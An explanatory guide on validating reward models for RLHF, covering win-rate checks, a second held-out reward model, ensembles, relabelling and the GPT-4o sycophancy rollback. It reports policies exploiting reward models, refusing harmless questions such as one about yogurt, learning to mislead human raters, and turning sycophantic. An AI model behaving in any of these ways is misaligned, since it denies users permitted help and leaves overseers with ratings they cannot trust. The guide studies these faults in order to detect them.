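|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 57% |
| 5 | 68% | 62% |
| 10 | 79% | 67% |
| 15 | 86% | 66% |
| 25 | 92% | 58% |

The company shouldn't stop training just because the prediction is already too high at 5 nats. Even harmless random noise makes the proxy reward rise faster than quality, and raters still prefer each checkpoint up to 10 nats more often than the one before. Training should stop when the prediction keeps rising but the win rate doesn't. A difference of less than about 3.5 points between two rows could be luck, so there is no clear difference between the checkpoints at 10 and 15 nats. The company should keep the one at 10 nats, which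 has moved less from the starting model, and confirm its win rate on new comparisons, because the best of five results is partly luck.

These pairs are not much use for recomputing the reward model's accuracy. Late in training, the reward model gives the checkpoint's answer the higher score on nearly every prompt, so its accuracy nearly equals the checkpoint's win rate. To test whether the reward model can still rank the answers it scores during training, the company needs pairs in which both answers come from the same checkpoint.

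A reward model will probably be less accurate at comparing answers that have been optimised against a reward model, even if it is sound. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a reward model on three sets of comparisons. It was 74 per cent accurate on answers that came mostly from their early models, 70 per cent on answers picked by best-of-N sampling, and 67 per cent on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop to good answers being harder to tell apart.

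The company should therefore have two raters judge some of the pairs. If their agreement falls from 73 to 65 per cent, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach also falls, from a range of 73 to 84 per cent to a range of 65 to 77 per cent. A drop in the reward model's accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent would then be unsurprising. If agreement stayed steady, the same drop would suggest that the reward model is getting worse at ranking the policy's answers.

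The predicted and actual win rates also have to come from the same kind of conversation. Bai and colleagues' reward model greatly overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the trained policies. In the crowdworkers' tests, the competing policies wrote every reply in the conversation, whereas the predictions came from single replies added to conversations that other models had written. When the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared.

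They also warn against adding up score gaps. If policy A scores 2 above B, and B scores 2 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat B 88 per cent of the time, and likewise B will beat C. It predicts that A will beat C 98 per cent of the time, but the true figure may well be lower, even if both 88 per cent predictions are right. Comparing every checkpoint directly with the starting policy avoids this problem.

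Preference is only one part of quality, so the company should also run its mathematics and programming tests on each checkpoint. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 passed over the checkpoints with the highest chat scores, as judged by a language model, and released one that did better at mathematics, programming and reasoning.

### What the comparisons cost

To detect a difference between win rates p and q four times in five, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each checkpoint needs about

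n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

comparisons. For 60 and 55 per cent, this is about 1,530. At the $300 per 1,000 that Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers, one checkpoint costs about $460 and ten cost $4,600. At 15 minutes per answer, one specialist would need 765 hours to judge 1,530 pairs, so the company can afford expert comparisons only for a smaller sample from one or two checkpoints.

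It takes fewer comparisons to test two checkpoints against each other than to test both against the starting policy. If they beat the starting policy 60 and 55 per cent of the time, the better one should win about 55 per cent of their direct comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Detecting that difference takes about 750 comparisons in total, instead of 3,060. The company can therefore test a few widely spaced checkpoints against the starting policy, then compare those near the peak with each other.

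Repeated testing produces false alarms. If each check has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a decline that isn't there, ten checks have a 22 per cent chance of showing at least one. A second batch of comparisons at the same checkpoint will usually show whether the decline is real, and is much less wasteful than abandoning a good run.

Widely spaced checks can miss a flaw that spreads quickly through the model's answers. Between checks, the company should track simple statistics that need no raters, such as average answer length and how often the model uses lists or refuses requests. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to collect comparisons before the next scheduled check.

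### A second reward model kept out of training

A second reward model can also score every checkpoint with little extra compute. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies against the first and used the second only to score the results. They did this for policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each policy with second reward models of the same seven sizes.

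The two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training. Later the second model's score fell behind the first's, which the researchers took as a sign that the policy was exploiting the first model. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The test requires training each model on half the data, but the researchers' formula for accuracy on helpfulness comparisons implies that this lowers accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

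Bai and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive, because both reward models may make the same mistakes. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across the starting policy's answers, and each reward model adds two errors with a variance of 0.5, one shared by both models and one its own. If true quality and the errors are all independent and normally distributed, true quality rises by half as much as the first model's score. The second model's score rises by 75 per cent as much, because it also includes the shared error. The comparison here measures how well the two models agree with each other, which can be much better than either agrees with the truth.

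Reward models can share errors because they were built from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five copies of a language model from different random seeds and making five reward models from each. The 25 reward models' accuracies on ordinary held-out comparisons of summaries and chat answers had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, but best-of-N sampling revealed large differences between them. Reward models from a different pretraining run scored the selected answers much lower than the reward model that had selected them, while those from the same run gave scores between the two. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that Bai and colleagues' test may understate overoptimisation, since its two reward models shared their pretraining data.

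Shared preference data causes the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the original, and with PaLM 2, a prompted language model that had not seen them. The PaLM 2 ratings showed more overoptimisation. The best second reward model therefore uses a different base model and comparisons from different raters, even if it is slightly less accurate.

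### When two reward models disagreed about refusals

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) present MAESTRO, a method that trains one policy to follow a stated mix of objectives, such as 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful. After training, they made a more independent check by rescoring answers from MAESTRO and several other methods with reward models that had played no part in training.

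On prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset, policies told to put harmlessness first refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but the held-out reward model penalised them. All the methods had this fault, so comparing their training scores would not have exposed it.

Rewards-in-Context teaches a policy to produce answers with a requested reward-model score. It did well under the reward models used in training but fell far behind the reinforcement learning methods under the held-out ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to suit the particular reward models it was trained with.

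A likely reason for the refusals is the harmlessness reward model's training data, the part of HH-RLHF that Bai and colleagues collected by asking crowdworkers to choose the more harmful answer. Such comparisons show a model what to avoid but rarely how to handle a sensitive question well. Bai and colleagues had seen a similar fault in their own early policies, which recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

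They diagnosed it by comparing the policy's scores with the scores of answers in the preference data. The policy's helpfulness scores were within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end, where the reward model had few training examples. Any developer can repeat this check without new labels by counting how many of the policy's answers score higher than 99 per cent of the answers in the reward model's training data.

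A disagreement between two reward models doesn't show which one is right. Anyone can settle the yogurt case by reading the answer, but a disputed medical answer needs an expert. The results also depend on which prompts are tested. Lee and colleagues found no such problem on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing is correct. A company that tested only on harmful requests would not learn that its policy refuses harmless ones.

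### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If a second reward model can reveal the first one's errors, developers may benefit from training against several at once, known as an ensemble. They usually average the models' scores, though some use the median or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Averaging works well when the models make different errors, because if one model scores an answer too highly, the others are unlikely to do the same.

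If every pair of members has errors with a correlation of ρ, then J members reduce the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this means a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and as they point out, noise in that judge looks like an error that all the members share.

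Combining several reward models in an ensemble still helps. In Eisenstein and colleagues' work on summaries, those selected by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time, according to an even larger one. Ensembles of five raised this to 87.3 per cent when the models came from the same pretraining run and to 90 per cent when they came from different runs. When Afrin and Shihab selected the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, averaging the scores of five reward models instead of using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overstatement in the scores. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average at selecting correct answers. The policy was very weak, solving 3 per cent of the problems on a single try, so the size of the gain may not carry over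 to stronger policies.

Averaging the scores of several reward models does not remove errors they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against five reward models from different pretraining runs, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so checking the data for a bias toward lists would have found nothing. Summaries doubled in length under an ensemble trained on summary quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. The researchers suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

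More recent work reaches similar conclusions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators first improved at mathematics and then got worse, while their combined reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased reward models brings the policy steadily closer to the one that training on the true reward would produce. But if the reward models share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one that training on their biased average would produce.

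Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that the scores are right. If five reward models all score lists one point too high, their scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation on the members' scores alone can separate a shared error from real quality. People should therefore judge a random sample of the policy's answers, including those on which all the reward models agree.

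### Relabelling and retraining

When raters' judgments diverge from the reward model's scores, the company can stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. To improve the policy further, it has to correct the reward model with comparisons of answers that the model misjudges.

Bai and colleagues did this in rounds. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and added the results to the existing data. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy. To check that the benefit didn't come merely from having more data, they compared two otherwise identical training runs with datasets of equal size. One used about 44,000 comparisons of their early models' answers. The other used about 15,000 of those comparisons, about 15,000 comparisons of answers picked by best-of-N, and about 15,000 comparisons of answers from policies trained with reinforcement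 learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the run with mixed data.

Optimised policies tend to write less varied answers, which makes the new comparisons less varied too. Bai and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting answers from several checkpoints and rounds at once.

Before retraining the reward model, the company should split the fresh comparisons by prompt and keep some out of training. It then has to rerun the earlier tests on the retrained model, because a correction can introduce a new shortcut. The score at which the old model became unreliable also does not apply to the new one.

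Relabelling can't correct a fault that the raters like. If most of them prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on their new comparisons will learn to reward flattery more precisely. Fixing this requires changing the rating instructions or the raters.

Raters can also miss faults. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human evaluators made more mistakes when judging answers from models trained to win their approval. Fresh human comparisons may therefore become less reliable as training goes on, even as the company relies on them more.

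Suppose half of the answers are correct before and after training, and raters approve 90 per cent of the correct ones. If they approve 20 per cent of the starting policy's wrong answers but 35 per cent of the trained policy's, overall approval rises from 55 to 62.5 per cent even though the answers are no more often correct. To detect this, the company can mix in questions with known answers and track how often raters approve wrong answers to them at each checkpoint. If the rate rises, raters need more time, access to sources or help from experts.

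### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went through several kinds of review before release. According to OpenAI, automated evaluations covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compared it with the existing one.

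The automated evaluations and the A/B test were favourable, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had added a reward signal based on the same kind of clicks. A policy trained on such a signal will tend to do well on a test that counts those clicks, whether or not its answers are better. A second reward model trained on the first one's data has the same weakness as a check.

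OpenAI had also tested the individual changes in the update, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. If so, developers have to validate reward signals together as well as separately, by training with the full combination at the weights they will use and checking the resulting policy.

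Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training techniques and system prompts and more safeguards for honesty. The later account announced changes to the review process:

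- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- Reviewers give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
- Evaluations before release include sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to test them and give feedback.

A company can also turn a tester's vague objection into a measurement before it decides. If a tester says a model feels too agreeable, the company can write 200 prompts in which the user states a false belief or a reckless plan, and count how often the old and new versions go along with it. Two hundred prompts are enough to detect a rise from 10 to 25 per cent almost every time, and the test should take days at most.

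### What a validation report should state

A validation report should let a reader who took no part in the work see what the company tested, on which answers, and how far the results extend. For the invented company, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Reinforcement learning on the English-language assistant, up to 10 nats; no approval for best-of-N |
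| Reward model | Version, base model, number and source of training comparisons, and who labelled them |
| Test set | 750 sealed pairs from the starting policy, with new prompts and new raters; opened once, on a stated date |
| Accuracy | 80% ± 2.9 points against single votes, with results for each important domain and the number of ties |
| Rater agreement | 73%, so the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84% |
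| Expert reference | Who the experts were, how many pairs they judged, and how often they agreed before discussion |
| Shortcuts | Accuracy of simple rules such as "pick the longer answer", and the results of each bias probe, including failures |
| Best-of-N curve | Checked quality at each N, by subject, with the position of any peak |
| Checkpoints | KL divergence, predicted win rate, raters' win rate and number of comparisons for each |
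| Second reward model | Its scores at each checkpoint, and any data, raters or base model it shares with the first |
| Stopping rule | The rule as written before training, and any departure from it |
| Objections | What testers disliked, how the company followed it up, and who decided to proceed |
| Expiry | New checks if the policy, prompts, reward weights or amount of optimisation changes |

The report should also say which of the three claims each result supports. In this example, the sealed votes support the prediction claim and the expert judgements support the quality claim. Only the checkpoint comparisons directly support the policy claim, and only up to 10 nats. If the company skipped a check, the report should say so, because readers may otherwise assume the reward model passed it.
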